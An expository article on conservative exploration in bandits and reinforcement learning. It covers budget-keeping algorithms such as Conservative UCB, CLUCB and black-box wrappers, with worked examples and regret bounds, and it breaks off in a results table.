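# Reductions for conservative exploration: making a standard bandit or reinforcement learning algorithm respect a performance baseline

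## Learning while staying above a baseline

Conservative exploration is the problem of learning by trial and error without ever falling far behind a policy already in use. It arises in bandit problems and reinforcement learning, where an algorithm improves its decisions using the rewards they bring. The algorithm has to try options it knows little about, and some of them will be worse than the existing policy. A conservative constraint requires the algorithm's total reward to stay, at all times, above a fixed fraction of what the existing policy would have earned.

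One way to meet the constraint is to leave the learning algorithm unchanged and add an outer procedure that tracks the reward earned above the required level. This procedure lets the learning algorithm act when the surplus is large enough and otherwise uses the existing policy. *Conservative Bandits* (Wu, Shariff and colleagues, 2016) gave the first algorithms of this sort, and *A Reduction-Based Framework for Conservative Bandits and Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2022; first circulated in 2021) turned the idea into a general method.

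### Bandits, policies and regret

In a multi-armed bandit problem, a learner repeatedly picks one of a fixed number of options, called arms, and receives a random reward whose average depends on the arm. In an example from *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019), a news site picks a headline for each new visitor and sees whether the visitor clicks. The site learns nothing about the headlines it did not show, so it has to explore. Foster and Rakhlin (2023), in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making*, give an example of what can go wrong without enough exploration. One arm always pays 0.5, and another pays 1 with probability 3/4 and 0 otherwise. If a learner tries each arm once and then always plays the one with the better average, there is a 1/4 chance that the second arm pays 0 on its first try and the learner never plays it again.

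Regret is the total expected reward a learner loses compared with always playing the best arm. The unlucky learner above never stops losing 0.25 per round, so its regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds. Good algorithms have regret that grows roughly like the square root of the number of rounds, so their average loss per round shrinks towards zero.

Many bandit algorithms use confidence bounds. From the rewards so far, the learner computes an interval for each arm that contains the arm's true average reward with high probability. The ends of this interval are the lower and upper confidence bounds. For example, if rewards lie between 0 and 1 and an arm has averaged 0.40 over 100 trials, Hoeffding's inequality gives a 95% interval from 0.26 to 0.54. Actual algorithms use somewhat wider intervals, because the intervals must hold for all arms and all rounds at once. The UCB (upper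 confidence bound) algorithm plays the arm with the highest upper bound, so it favours arms that look good or have had few trials. Conservative exploration also needs the lower bound, which serves as a certificate that the arm's true average is very probably at least that high.

In a linear bandit, each arm has d known features, and its expected reward is the inner product of those features with d unknown weights that all arms share. *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (Kazerouni, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2016) is motivated by personalised advertising, where the features can describe an ad together with the visitor who might see it, and a click on one ad is evidence about every ad with similar features.

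In reinforcement learning, actions also affect what happens later. An episodic Markov decision process runs in episodes of H steps. At each step the learner sees a state, takes an action, collects a reward and moves to a new state, which depends on the previous state and action and partly on chance. For example, a course of treatment over ten visits could be one episode, where the state is the patient's condition and the action is the choice of drug. A poor choice at the first visit can leave the patient worse off at later ones. A policy is a rule that gives an action for every state and step. Its value, V(π), is the average total reward it earns in an episode. A bandit is the special case with one state and one step, so a policy is an arm and its value is the arm's average reward. This lets Yang and colleagues use one notation for all the settings, with a bandit round treated as an episode.

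### The conservative constraint

Wu and colleagues introduce the constraint with a fictional company, Zonlex, which earns a small sum for every click on its website. Its engineers have spent many years refining how they choose the site's content. The manager suspects that some alternative would earn more and wants to use a bandit algorithm to find it, but the company needs its cash and cannot lose more than 10% of current revenue at any time. An ordinary bandit algorithm does not guarantee this, especially at the start, when it explores most.

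Write V₀ for the value of the baseline policy, the one already in use (μ₀ when it is a single arm), and π₁, π₂, … for the policies that the learner plays. The conservative constraint is then

V(π₁) + V(π₂) + … + V(πₜ) ≥ (1 − α) · t · V₀  for every t = 1, 2, 3, …

The conservative level α, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of the baseline's reward that the learner may give up. For Zonlex it is 0.1. At α = 0 the learner may never fall behind the baseline, and at α = 1 the constraint is always satisfied if rewards cannot be negative.

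Much of the difficulty comes from having to meet the constraint for every t. A learner that had to reach 90% of the baseline's revenue only at the end of the year could explore freely in January and make up the loss later, but Zonlex might not last that long. Kazerouni and colleagues make the related point that a manager who sees the losses pass the threshold will switch the algorithm off, so it will never reach the stage at which it beats the old strategy.

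The formula counts expected rewards, so an unlucky round cannot by itself violate the constraint. If the constraint instead compared actual clicks with a fixed line of 0.45 per visitor, a baseline page that draws a click from half its visitors would violate it whenever the first visitor did not click. The learner's choice of policies is still random because it depends on noisy data. The usual guarantee is therefore that the constraint holds in all rounds at once with probability at least 1 − δ, for a small δ that the operator sets.

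Papers also usually assume that the operator knows V₀, because the baseline has been running for a long time. But as Kazerouni and colleagues note for the linear case, data from the baseline determine the unknown weights only in the directions that the baseline's actions cover. Playing the baseline is therefore safe but teaches the learner little about the alternatives.

### The budget, round by round

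The budget is the total expected reward so far, minus what the constraint requires:

Zₜ = V(π₁) + … + V(πₜ) − (1 − α) · t · V₀

The constraint holds exactly when the budget never drops below zero. Each round changes the budget by V(πₜ) − (1 − α)V₀. A baseline round, in which the baseline policy acts, always adds αV₀. An exploratory round, in which the learning algorithm acts, may increase or decrease the budget.

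Wu and colleagues ran their experiments on a bandit with five arms. The baseline arm earns 0.5 on average, the best arm 0.6, and the other three 0.4 each. With α = 0.1, the constraint requires 0.45 a round. The baseline gap Δ₀, which is how much more the best policy earns per round than the baseline, is 0.1.

| Arm | Expected reward | Change in budget | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.5 | +0.05 | 0.1 |
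| Best arm | 0.6 | +0.15 | 0 |
| Any of the other three | 0.4 | −0.05 | 0.2 |
| An arm that pays nothing | 0 | −0.45 | 0.6 |

Every arm in this bandit has a positive average reward, but the learner doesn't know that at the start. It knows only that an untried arm's average reward is not negative, so it has to allow for zero. To be safe, it needs a surplus of 0.45 before the first trial, which takes nine baseline rounds at 0.05 a round. If it started with an arm that has an average reward of 0.4 instead, it would fall short of the required 0.45 and break the constraint in round one.

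The learner described below is very cautious. It knows what the baseline earns, and it counts every trial of another arm as earning zero, regardless of the actual reward.

| After round | Arms played since the last line | Total expected reward | Required | Budget | Budget with trials entered at zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | baseline, nine times | 4.50 | 4.05 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 10 | a 0.4 arm | 4.90 | 4.50 | 0.40 | 0.00 |
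| 19 | baseline, nine times | 9.40 | 8.55 | 0.85 | 0.45 |
| 20 | best arm | 10.00 | 9.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

By round 20 the learner has a true budget of 1.00 but can't verify any of it. If this continued, it could explore in one round out of ten forever, the same share as in an A/B test on 10% of the traffic, which is the standard practice Zonlex's manager has in mind. In the other nine rounds it would play the baseline and lose 0.1 each time, so its regret would grow in proportion to time however much it learned about the arms.

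Certificates free up the difference between the last two columns. For the arm with 100 trials and a lower confidence bound of 0.26, one more trial uses at most 0.19 of the budget, which four baseline rounds cover. The learner can also count the 100 past trials at 0.26 each instead of zero, which adds 26 to the budget it can guarantee, as much as 520 baseline rounds would add. Once an arm's lower bound passes 0.45, further rounds on that arm no longer use up the budget. The best arm reaches that point after roughly 80 trials if its observed average is 0.6 and the learner uses the same simple 95% interval.

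### Limits on a cost, and limits on every round

Other work on safe learning puts the limit somewhere else. In a constrained Markov decision process it applies to a separate signal, a cost, that may have nothing to do with the reward. *Cancellation-Free Constrained SquareCB for Safe Controller Selection* (2026) has an example in which the learner chooses among controllers and must keep their average overshoot to 1.75 cm. The policy with the smallest loss overshoots by about 2.0 cm, so the limit excludes it permanently. (What that paper calls the budget is this cap on overshoot, and has nothing to do with saved reward.)

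A conservative constraint never excludes the best policy, because that policy earns at least as much as the baseline. *Conservative Exploration for Policy Optimization via Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (Daoudi, Formoso and colleagues, 2023) explains that a constrained Markov decision process restricts the optimal policy, whereas conservative exploration restricts the learning algorithm on its way to that policy. A learner that closes in on the best policy earns more than the constraint requires in almost every round, so it may well be possible to prove that being conservative lowers its reward only in the early rounds.

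A stricter rule compares reward with the baseline separately in each round. *Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits* (2026) requires every action to earn at least (1 − α) times what the baseline would have earned in that round. In the five-armed bandit, this would forbid the 0.4 arms, because reward saved in earlier rounds could not offset the loss from trying one. For the same reason, methods that rely on a budget do not work under this rule.

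### What a reduction is

In computer science, a reduction solves one problem using a solution to another. For example, one can find the median of a list by sorting it and taking the middle entry. A reduction is black-box if it relies only on what the inner procedure delivers, not on how it works. Any correct sorting routine can be used to find the median, and a faster one speeds up the search with no other change. Foster and Rakhlin present a black-box reduction for contextual bandits, in which the learner sees some information about each case before deciding. An off-the-shelf prediction model estimates the rewards, and a separate rule turns the estimates into decisions.

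In conservative exploration, the inner procedure, or base learner, is an ordinary bandit or reinforcement learning algorithm that does not account for the constraint. The outer procedure, or wrapper, decides in each round whether to run the base learner's policy or the baseline. In its simplest round-by-round form, the wrapper calculates the lowest the budget could be if the base learner's proposed policy ran. If that value is zero or more, the wrapper runs the policy and the base learner learns from the result. Otherwise, the wrapper runs the baseline, pausing the base learner and keeping its proposal until the budget has recovered.

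Since the base learner's clock stands still during baseline rounds, the total regret splits into two parts:

regret = (regret of the base learner over its own rounds) + (number of baseline rounds) × Δ₀

Existing theory already covers the first part. For many base learners, the regret after n of their own rounds is at most C√n, ignoring logarithmic factors, where the regret constant C depends on the setting. Yang and colleagues give C as √A for a bandit with A arms, d for a linear bandit with d features, and √(H³SA) for a Markov decision process with S states, A actions and H steps. With five arms, C is about 2.2, so C√n is about 220 over 10,000 rounds, while playing the baseline throughout would lose 1,000.

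The remaining step is to count the baseline rounds. If that count depends on the base learner only through C, one proof covers every setting, and finding a base learner with a smaller C also improves the conservative version. Yang and colleagues contrast this with the earlier literature, where each setting had its own ad hoc algorithm and analysis.

How far a wrapper can treat the base learner as a black box depends on what the wrapper knows. If it knows C, the baseline's value and the baseline gap, it needs only the base learner's decisions. When the gap is unknown, Yang and colleagues also require the base learner to supply certificates for the policies it proposes, which not every algorithm can do. The form of the constraint also matters. *Three Worlds for the Price of a Logarithm* (2026) limits the total loss against a baseline to a logarithmic amount. It relates its accounting to the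 budget of Yang and colleagues, but cautions that anyone using a wrapper with a different constraint and different feedback must check the wrapper's assumptions before relying on its guarantee.

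## 2016: the first budget-keeping algorithms and the first wrapper

The simplest way to meet the conservative constraint is to save first and learn afterwards. Zonlex plans only five years ahead, so it could keep its existing website until its surplus covers anything it might lose by learning in the time left. Wu and colleagues call this strategy BudgetFirst and show that it gives up far more reward than necessary. They propose two alternatives that switch between saving and exploring. Conservative UCB modifies UCB for arms with random rewards. The safe-playing strategy is a wrapper that works with many base learners, even if an adversary chooses the rewards.

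### BudgetFirst

BudgetFirst requires the operator to know the number of rounds n, called the horizon, and a bound on the base learner's regret over that horizon. Suppose the bound is C√n. If the baseline runs first and the base learner afterwards, the total expected reward after t rounds is at least tμ₀ − C√n, because the best arm earns at least μ₀ per round. The constraint requires (1 − α)tμ₀. It is therefore safe to start the base learner after

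t₀ = C√n / (αμ₀)

baseline rounds.

In the five-armed bandit of the previous section, each baseline round adds αμ₀ = 0.05 to the budget. With C = 4, somewhat above √5 to leave a little room for constants, the base learner could lose up to 400 over 10,000 rounds, so BudgetFirst plays the baseline for the first 8,000. Over a million rounds, it would play the baseline for the first 80,000.

These baseline rounds add t₀Δ₀ to the regret. With a gap of 0.1, 8,000 rounds add 800, twice the most the base learner could lose over the whole horizon. If the best arm earned 1 instead of 0.6, they would add 4,000. In the worst case, BudgetFirst multiplies the ordinary regret by a factor of order 1/(αμ₀), and a longer horizon does not reduce that factor.

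Most of this saving is unnecessary, because it only has to cover the base learner's early losses. Yang and colleagues later showed that a one-off saving whose size does not depend on the horizon is enough.

### Conservative UCB

Wu and colleagues number the baseline as arm 0 and the other arms from 1 to K, so K = 4 in the running example. In each round t, Conservative UCB does the following:

1. It computes a confidence interval for every arm. The baseline's mean μ₀ is known, so both ends of its interval are μ₀.
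2. It finds the arm with the highest upper bound, which is the arm that UCB would play.
3. It computes a lower bound on what the budget would be if it played that arm. To do this, it adds up the current lower bounds of the arms it played in all earlier rounds, adds the lower bound of the proposed arm, and subtracts the required (1 − α)tμ₀.
4. If the result is zero or more, it plays the proposed arm. Otherwise it plays the baseline.

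The third step applies the latest lower bounds to old rounds, so the learner's guaranteed budget may grow without further baseline rounds.

After s trials of an arm, the interval extends √(ψ(s)/s) on either side of the observed average. The function ψ must be large enough for all intervals to be valid in all rounds with probability at least 1 − δ. Wu and colleagues' simplest choice is ψ(s) = 2 log(Ks³/δ), which allows for noise about as large as that of a normal distribution with variance 1.

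Intervals this wide make the learner very slow to start. Suppose δ is 1/10,000 and every observed average equals the true one. The best arm's lower bound then stays at zero for about 140 trials, which take roughly 3,600 rounds. During those rounds the learner explores only one round in ten, like the very cautious learner of the previous section. The lower bound passes 0.45 after about 3,100 trials, compared with about 80 for the simple 95% interval.

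Wu and colleagues also give a narrower interval that works better in practice, in which ψ depends on the number of trials only through the logarithm of a logarithm. One reviewer for ICML, the machine learning conference that published the paper, called this "a little magical" and asked for a proof.

When the test fails, the learner could also improve on the fallback in step 4 by playing the arm with the highest lower bound, which may by then exceed μ₀. If the intervals are valid, this arm adds at least as much to the budget as the baseline does and loses no more reward. Wu and colleagues prefer this version in practice, but argue that it reduces the regret by at most a constant factor. Another ICML reviewer asked why the algorithm does not choose the arm with the highest upper bound among those that pass the test.

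### The price of the constraint

With probability at least 1 − δ, Conservative UCB satisfies the constraint in every round and has regret of order at most

√(nKL) + KL/(αμ₀)

where L = ψ(n) grows only logarithmically with n. The first term is the regret of ordinary UCB, and the second is the price of the constraint. BudgetFirst multiplies the first term by about 1/(αμ₀), while Conservative UCB adds a separate term that hardly grows with the horizon. The extra loss per round therefore shrinks towards zero.

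Wu and colleagues also give a more detailed bound that depends on the gaps between the arms. Write Δᵢ for how much more the best arm earns per round than arm i. The extra regret is then at most

2(K + 1)Δ₀/(αμ₀) + (6L/(αμ₀)) · Σᵢ Δ₀ / max{Δᵢ, Δ₀ − Δᵢ}

where the sum runs over the K arms other than the baseline. In the running example the best arm contributes 1 to the sum, and each of the 0.4 arms contributes 0.5. If those three arms earned nothing at all, each would contribute only 0.17, because UCB drops clearly bad arms quickly.

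Wu and colleagues conclude that even a very small α can add little regret if the baseline is nearly optimal and most other arms are clearly worse. Their formula supports this only partly, because the best arm has a gap of zero and so always contributes 1 to the sum. Unless the baseline is itself the best arm, the bound on the extra regret is at least 6L/(αμ₀).

To see why the number of baseline rounds stays limited, consider the last one. The learner played the baseline in that round because the test failed, so the guaranteed budget would have been negative. Each of the T₀ earlier baseline rounds had added αμ₀, so the exploratory rounds must have used up nearly all of that. If Tᵢ is the number of trials of arm i, those trials lower the guaranteed budget by at most about

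Sᵢ = Tᵢ · ((1 − α)μ₀ − μᵢ) + √(L · Tᵢ)

The first part is the arm's true shortfall against the required reward, which is negative for a good arm. The second part comes from the learner's uncertainty about the arm. Summing over the arms gives αμ₀T₀ ≤ 1 + S₁ + … + S_K.

The best arm in the example earns 0.15 more per round than the constraint requires. Its Sᵢ rises to about 1.7L after about 11L trials and then falls, because the true surplus grows faster than the uncertainty. An arm with mean 0.4 falls short by 0.05 per trial, but UCB stops playing it after about 4L/Δᵢ² = 100L trials, when its upper bound drops below the best arm's mean. By then its Sᵢ is at most about 15L. These limits depend on the horizon only through L, so dividing their sum by αμ₀ gives a limit on T₀ that grows only logarithmically with n.

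The constants are large, however. With the simple choice of ψ, a horizon of 10,000 and δ = 1/10,000, L is about 76 and the bound on the extra regret is about 23,000, while playing the baseline in every round would lose only 1,000. The theorem shows how the extra regret depends on K, α and μ₀, but at this horizon it doesn't give a meaningful estimate of its size.

### An unknown baseline mean, and a constraint on average

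If the operator does not know μ₀, the learner can estimate it like the mean of any other arm. The baseline's mean enters the budget twice, once for the reward that the baseline rounds have earned and once for the reward that the constraint requires. Together these come to

(T₀ − (1 − α)t) · μ₀

where T₀ is the number of baseline rounds so far. The factor in front of μ₀ is usually negative, so a cautious learner has to use the upper confidence bound for μ₀. After 10,000 rounds, of which 3,000 were baseline rounds, the factor is −6,000. An upper bound that is 0.01 too high then takes 60 off the guaranteed budget. If the factor is not negative, the baseline rounds alone have already earned enough to meet the constraint.

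Wu and colleagues prove nearly the same regret bound for this version, with a 7 in place of the 6. If the learner has played the baseline only rarely, those rounds have added little regret. Once it has played the baseline more than about 4L/Δ₀² times, its estimate is within Δ₀/2 of μ₀, which is accurate enough for the rest of the proof.

When the constraint only needs to hold on average across runs, Wu and colleagues run the same algorithm with δ = 1/n and a slightly stricter conservative level, α′ = (α − δ)/(1 − δ). For α = 0.1 and n = 10,000, α′ is about 0.0999. Even if the learner earned nothing in every run with an invalid interval, its expected reward would be at least (1 − δ)(1 − α′) = 1 − α times the baseline's. Those runs add at most δn = 1 to the expected regret. The method requires α to be larger than 1/n. If α is only of order 1/n, the learner is allowed to lose only a constant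 amount in total, however long it runs, so it can hardly explore.

### The safe-playing strategy

In an adversarial bandit, the rewards can be any sequence of numbers between 0 and 1, including one picked to do as much damage as possible by an opponent who knows the learner's algorithm but cannot predict its random choices. Regret here is measured against the best single arm in hindsight. An arm's past rewards do not limit its future ones, so UCB-style confidence intervals no longer help. Wu and colleagues assume that the baseline's reward is exactly μ₀ in every round and apply the constraint to the rewards actually received.

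The safe-playing strategy lets the base learner act in round t if the total reward from earlier rounds is already at least (1 − α)μ₀t, and otherwise plays the baseline. Since the next reward cannot be negative, the constraint holds with certainty. In the running example, the base learner may first act in round 10, after nine baseline rounds have earned 4.5. If it then receives a reward of 0.7, the total of 5.2 exceeds the 4.95 required for round 11, so it may act again. Conservative UCB would still have counted the reward from that first trial as zero.

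The wrapper uses only μ₀, α and the rewards received, so it does not need certificates, the horizon or the regret constant C. One ICML reviewer described the method as a reduction, and another called it a general "template" for any algorithm with a suitable regret bound.

Wu and colleagues call a base learner admissible if, for any δ, its regret stays below some bound R̂ₜ in all rounds t at once with probability at least 1 − δ, and this bound grows more slowly than t. The bound must hold in all rounds, not just at one fixed horizon, because nobody knows in advance how many rounds the base learner will have played when the wrapper interrupts it. The base learner must also have the baseline among its arms, so that its regret bound covers the comparison with μ₀.

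Their example of an admissible algorithm is EXP3-IX, from Neu's *Explore no more* (2015). EXP3-IX draws arms at random, giving more weight to arms with lower estimated losses. A standard estimate divides the observed loss by the probability p of choosing the arm, which can produce huge values when p is small. Earlier algorithms with high-probability guarantees limited this by regularly choosing an arm uniformly at random, including arms already known to be bad. EXP3-IX instead divides by p + γ, for a small positive γ, and needs no forced exploration. One version requires neither the horizon nor δ as an input, so its bound can be applied to every round t with failure probability δ/(2t²), and these probabilities add up to less than δ.

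For any admissible base learner, the wrapped algorithm's regret after n rounds is at most

t₀ + R̂ₙ, where t₀ is the largest t with αμ₀t ≤ R̂ₜ + μ₀

with probability at least 1 − δ. The proof again considers the last baseline round, τ. Over its own rounds before τ, the base learner earned at least as much as the baseline would have, minus its regret bound. The total reward before τ was therefore at least μ₀(τ − 1) − R̂_τ. But the test failed in round τ, so the total was below (1 − α)μ₀τ. Both can hold only if αμ₀τ ≤ R̂_τ + μ₀, which means that τ is at most t₀. After that round the base learner acts without interruption.

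If the regret bound is C√t, then t₀ is approximately (C/(αμ₀))². With C = 4 in the running example this is (4/0.05)², or about 6,400 rounds. BudgetFirst would need 8,000 baseline rounds for a horizon of 10,000 and 80,000 for a million, whereas the wrapper's limit is 6,400 in both cases. But a value of 4 is optimistic for EXP3-IX. The guarantee that Wu and colleagues derive for it has an extra term of

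49K log K · log²(4n²/δ) / (αμ₀)²

which is about 90 million for K = 4, n = 10,000 and δ = 1/10,000.

Ignoring logarithmic factors, the extra regret is of order K/(αμ₀)², compared with K/(αμ₀) for Conservative UCB. At αμ₀ = 0.05, it is 20 times as large. With random rewards, a large gap Δ₀ increases the regret from each baseline round, but the best arm also refills the budget faster, so there are fewer such rounds. The adversarial proof cannot use this link. It relies only on the base learner staying close to the baseline, and it counts a full unit of regret for every round up to t₀. Wu and colleagues left open whether a better algorithm or a tighter analysis could remove the square, or whether the adversarial problem is inherently harder.

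Nearly the same test also works for random rewards. An ICML reviewer objected that, for a manager who needs cash, the constraint should apply to actual rather than expected revenue. *A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems* (Du, Wang and Huang, 2020) applies it this way with a wrapper called GenCB, which compares the rewards received with the required total. GenCB meets the constraint with certainty because the paper assumes that the baseline's reward is a known constant, or at least lies in a known interval above zero. Its extra expected regret is Δ₀ times a number that depends on the bandit but not on the horizon.

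### What any conservative learner must lose

*The Pareto Regret Frontier for Bandits* (Lattimore, 2015), published the year before *Conservative Bandits*, studied a learner that favours one arm. For example, a company might want especially low regret if its existing strategy turns out to be best. Lattimore proved that if an algorithm guarantees regret of at most B compared with one of K arms, its worst-case regret compared with some other arm is at least of order nK/B. More precisely, a list of guarantees B₁, …, B_K is achievable, up to constant factors, exactly when each Bᵢ is at least the sum of n/Bⱼ over all other arms j, or equals n.

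If the learner could see the rewards of all arms in every round, it could keep its regret compared with one favourite arm constant, with almost no increase in its worst-case regret compared with the others. But a bandit learner has to play another arm to find out that it is better, so if its regret compared with one arm is constant, its worst-case regret compared with every other arm grows in proportion to n.

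The conservative constraint also limits regret against one arm, the baseline, to αμ₀t after t rounds. In the running example, this limit is 500 after 10,000 rounds, well above the ordinary √(nK) = 200. But after 100 rounds it is only 5, while √(100K) is 20. The two are equal at t = K/(αμ₀)² = 1,600, so the constraint is hard to meet in the early rounds.

Wu and colleagues proved a lower bound for any algorithm that meets the constraint in expectation at round n, whatever the other arms' means between 0 and 1. For at least one choice of those means, the algorithm's expected regret is at least

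max{ K / ((16e + 8)αμ₀), √(Kn) / √(16e + 8) }

where 16e + 8 is about 51.5. The theorem assumes normally distributed noise with variance 1. It also requires both μ₀ and 1 − μ₀ to be at least √(K/n) times the larger of 1/(2√α) and √(e + 1/2). In the running example that threshold is 0.036, which a baseline mean of 0.5 easily exceeds.

The proof compares a bandit in which the baseline is slightly better than every other arm with K variants, in each of which one of those arms is slightly better than the baseline. To have low regret in every variant, the learner must try each of those arms often enough to detect the difference. In the first bandit, each of these trials loses reward relative to the baseline, and if α is small, the total loss would exceed what the constraint allows.

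Up to logarithms, this bound matches the worst-case regret of Conservative UCB, so no algorithm can entirely avoid the regret added by the constraint. But the term with α is the larger one only when α is very small, below about 0.0056 in the running example. At α = 0.1 the lower bound is about 28, the same as without the constraint. Yang and colleagues also point out that the bound K/(αμ₀) requires Δ₀/(αμ₀ + Δ₀) to be at least 0.9. In the running example this ratio is 0.67.

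The lower bound uses the constraint only at round n, so allowing an algorithm to break the constraint earlier would improve the best achievable worst-case regret by at most logarithmic factors. Allowing early violations can still make a large difference on a particular bandit, as the simulations showed.

### The simulations

Wu and colleagues compared five algorithms on the five-armed bandit: UCB, Conservative UCB with and without knowledge of μ₀, BudgetFirst, and Lattimore's Unbalanced MOSS. MOSS is a variant of UCB whose worst-case regret is of order √(nK), without UCB's logarithmic factor. The unbalanced version subtracts Bᵢ/n from each arm's upper bound, where Bᵢ is the regret the operator is willing to accept relative to that arm. It also adjusts the width of the bounds.

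With the settings Wu and colleagues chose, Bᵢ is about 143 for the baseline and 280 for each other arm at a horizon of 10,000 and α = 0.1. This lowers the baseline's upper bound by 0.014 and the others' by 0.028. These reductions are small, and the algorithm does not check the budget, so it explores freely from the start.

The first experiment fixed the horizon at 10,000 rounds, varied α from 0 to 1 and averaged about 4,000 runs for each value. Conservative UCB lost more reward as the constraint became stricter. Having to estimate μ₀ made relatively little difference. Even at α = 1, where the constraint has no effect, the version given μ₀ did better because it did not need trials to estimate the baseline. BudgetFirst had the same advantage at α = 1, but for stricter constraints it first had to build a large budget. With C = 4, it would need about 900 baseline rounds even at α = 0.9.

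Unbalanced MOSS had very good expected regret but broke the constraint in the early rounds. Its advantage over Conservative UCB gives an idea of how much reward a learner loses by respecting the constraint in every round rather than only at the end. Favouring an arm also had a clear drawback in Lattimore's own simulations, which used two and ten arms over 5,000 rounds. With ten arms, Unbalanced MOSS beat ordinary MOSS when one of the two most favoured arms was the best, and did worse when any of the other eight was.

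In the second experiment, Wu and colleagues set α to 0.1 and varied the horizon up to 100,000 rounds. At long horizons, Conservative UCB's average regret per round was nearly as low as UCB's, as one would expect if the constraint adds regret that hardly grows with time. Both experiments used the same five means, with the second-best arm as the baseline. Neither experiment included the safe-playing strategy, so the paper contains a proof but no measurements for the first black-box wrapper.

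## 2016 to 2020: a separate algorithm and proof for each setting

Conservative UCB learns about each arm separately, so in the worst case the regret that the constraint adds grows linearly with the number of arms. The algorithm is therefore a poor fit for a site with thousands of ads, or for a medical problem with more treatment policies than anyone could try. Between 2016 and 2020, researchers adapted Conservative UCB to such problems one at a time. Each adaptation needed a new way to compute a guaranteed budget and a new proof that baseline rounds are rare.

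### CLUCB: certificates from an ellipsoid

Kazerouni and colleagues adapted the method to linear bandits as conservative linear UCB (CLUCB). The available actions and their features may change from round to round, so the baseline is a rule that picks an action in each round, and its expected reward may also vary. CLUCB requires the operator to know this expected reward in every round, even when the learner plays a different action. An advertiser would need a prediction for each visitor instead of a single average μ₀.

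The learner estimates the d unknown weights by regularised least squares, a form of linear regression that pulls the estimates slightly towards zero. Around the estimate θ̂ it draws an ellipsoid, the set of all weight vectors θ with

(θ − θ̂)ᵀ V (θ − θ̂) ≤ β²

The matrix V equals λI plus the sum of φφᵀ over the feature vectors φ of all exploratory actions so far, where λ sets the strength of the regularisation. The radius is

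β = σ√(d · log((1 + (m + 1)D²/λ)/δ)) + B√λ

after m exploratory rounds, where σ is the noise level and D and B are upper limits on the lengths of the feature and weight vectors. With probability at least 1 − δ, the ellipsoid contains the true weights in every round. It is thin in directions the learner has tried often and long in the others. An ad that nobody has seen yet can therefore have a useful certificate if the learner has shown enough similar ads.

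In each round, CLUCB does the following:

1. The base learner, linear UCB, proposes the action with the highest upper bound.
2. CLUCB adds the features of the proposed action to those of all earlier exploratory actions. It then finds the weights in the ellipsoid for which this sum earns the least.
3. It adds the known reward from the baseline rounds and compares the result with (1 − α) times what the baseline would have earned in all rounds so far.
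4. If the result is high enough, it plays the proposed action. Otherwise it plays the baseline and leaves the ellipsoid unchanged.

Step 2 uses a single weight vector for all rounds, and the weights that are worst for one action may be good for another. Its lower bound is therefore at least as high as the sum of separate lower bounds for each action.

The proof again considers the last baseline round. Let N be the number of baseline rounds before it and m the number of exploratory rounds, counting the rejected proposal. Let r be the least the baseline earns in any round, and Δ the smallest gap between the baseline and the best action. Since the test failed,

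αrN ≤ −(αr + Δ)m + c√m

where c is of order d(B√λ + σ), up to logarithms. If the learner always played the best action, each exploratory round would add at least αr + Δ to the budget. The term c√m covers both its mistakes and its uncertainty. The right-hand side is largest at m = (c/(2(αr + Δ)))², where it equals c²/(4(αr + Δ)). So N is at most of order

d²(B√λ + σ)² / (αr(αr + Δ))

times a squared logarithm. The total regret is that of linear UCB, about d√n after n rounds, plus the number of baseline rounds times the largest gap.

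Kazerouni and colleagues present this as an improvement on Conservative UCB because the added regret does not grow with the horizon. That holds for a fixed δ, but as Du and colleagues point out, researchers often set δ to 1/n, which makes the added regret depend on the logarithm of the horizon. The constants are also large. With α = 0.1, a baseline that earns 0.5, a gap of 0.1, four features, and σ and B√λ both equal to 1, the bound on the number of baseline rounds is about 970,000 before counting the logarithms.

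In simulations, the learner needed far fewer. Kazerouni and colleagues drew 100 arms with four random features each, used the tenth-best arm as the baseline and averaged 1,000 runs of 40,000 rounds. CLUCB played the baseline at first, and its average regret per round then approached that of linear UCB, sooner for larger α. CLUCB never broke the constraint, whereas linear UCB broke it in a significant share of the first 1,000 rounds, especially when α was small. The arms and their features stayed fixed, so the experiment did not test the changing contexts that the theory allows.

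If the operator does not know the baseline's rewards, a second version estimates them from the same ellipsoid. It compares a lower bound on what the learner has earned with an upper bound on what the baseline would have earned. It also uses data from baseline rounds, but still requires r as an input. Its bound on the number of baseline rounds has (αr)² in the denominator instead of αr(αr + Δ), so the bound no longer shrinks when the gap Δ is large. With the values above, this change alone triples the bound.

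### CLUCB2: better accounting and a wider choice

Conservative algorithms incur more regret from estimating their budget cautiously than from the constraint itself. Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2020) showed this in *Improved Algorithms for Conservative Exploration in Bandits*, using a version of Conservative UCB that checks the true budget, which a real learner cannot observe. This version had almost the same regret as ordinary UCB, while the actual Conservative UCB had much higher regret.

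Their algorithm, CLUCB2, therefore changes how the learner counts past rewards. (Kazerouni and colleagues used the same name for their version with an unknown baseline.) CLUCB works out what past actions must have earned from its estimate of the weights. CLUCB2 adds up the rewards it actually received in its m exploratory rounds and subtracts a margin for luck:

σ√(2mL) + (2/3)L, with L = log(3m²/δ)

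This margin comes from Freedman's inequality, which limits how far a sum of random rewards can stray from the sum of their expected values. It does not depend on the number of features, d, whereas the ellipsoid's margin grows with √d. For example, with 100 features, noise of 0.1, feature and weight vectors of length at most 1, λ = 0.5 and δ = 0.01, CLUCB2 subtracts about 33 after 1,000 exploratory rounds, while the ellipsoid may subtract up to about 133. The learner still needs the ellipsoid to judge the next action, but only for that one round. Garcelon and colleagues could not prove that their test is always less strict.

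CLUCB2 also considers other actions when the one linear UCB proposes fails the test. It picks the one with the highest upper bound among those that pass, provided that this bound exceeds the baseline's reward. The learner can then gain information in a round that would otherwise have gone to the baseline. But the wrapper now needs the base learner's upper bounds for all actions, not just its proposal, so it is harder to combine with an arbitrary algorithm.

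The theory shows little of CLUCB2's benefit. Garcelon and colleagues prove a bound of the same order as CLUCB's when the gap is small, with the constant reduced from 114 to 48. They also correct a misprint in CLUCB's theorem, which had an extra factor in the denominator. The printed bound for CLUCB2 has (αr)² in the denominator even though the baseline's rewards are known, so it may be worse than CLUCB's when the baseline is far from optimal.

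The experiments show a larger difference. Garcelon and colleagues generated 70 bandits, each with ten arms that pay 0 or 1, and ran every algorithm 40 times on each over a million rounds. The baseline was the fourth-best arm and α was 0.05. They report the bandit on which their method helped least:

| Change to Conservative UCB | Reduction in regret |
|---|---|
| New margin only | 43% |
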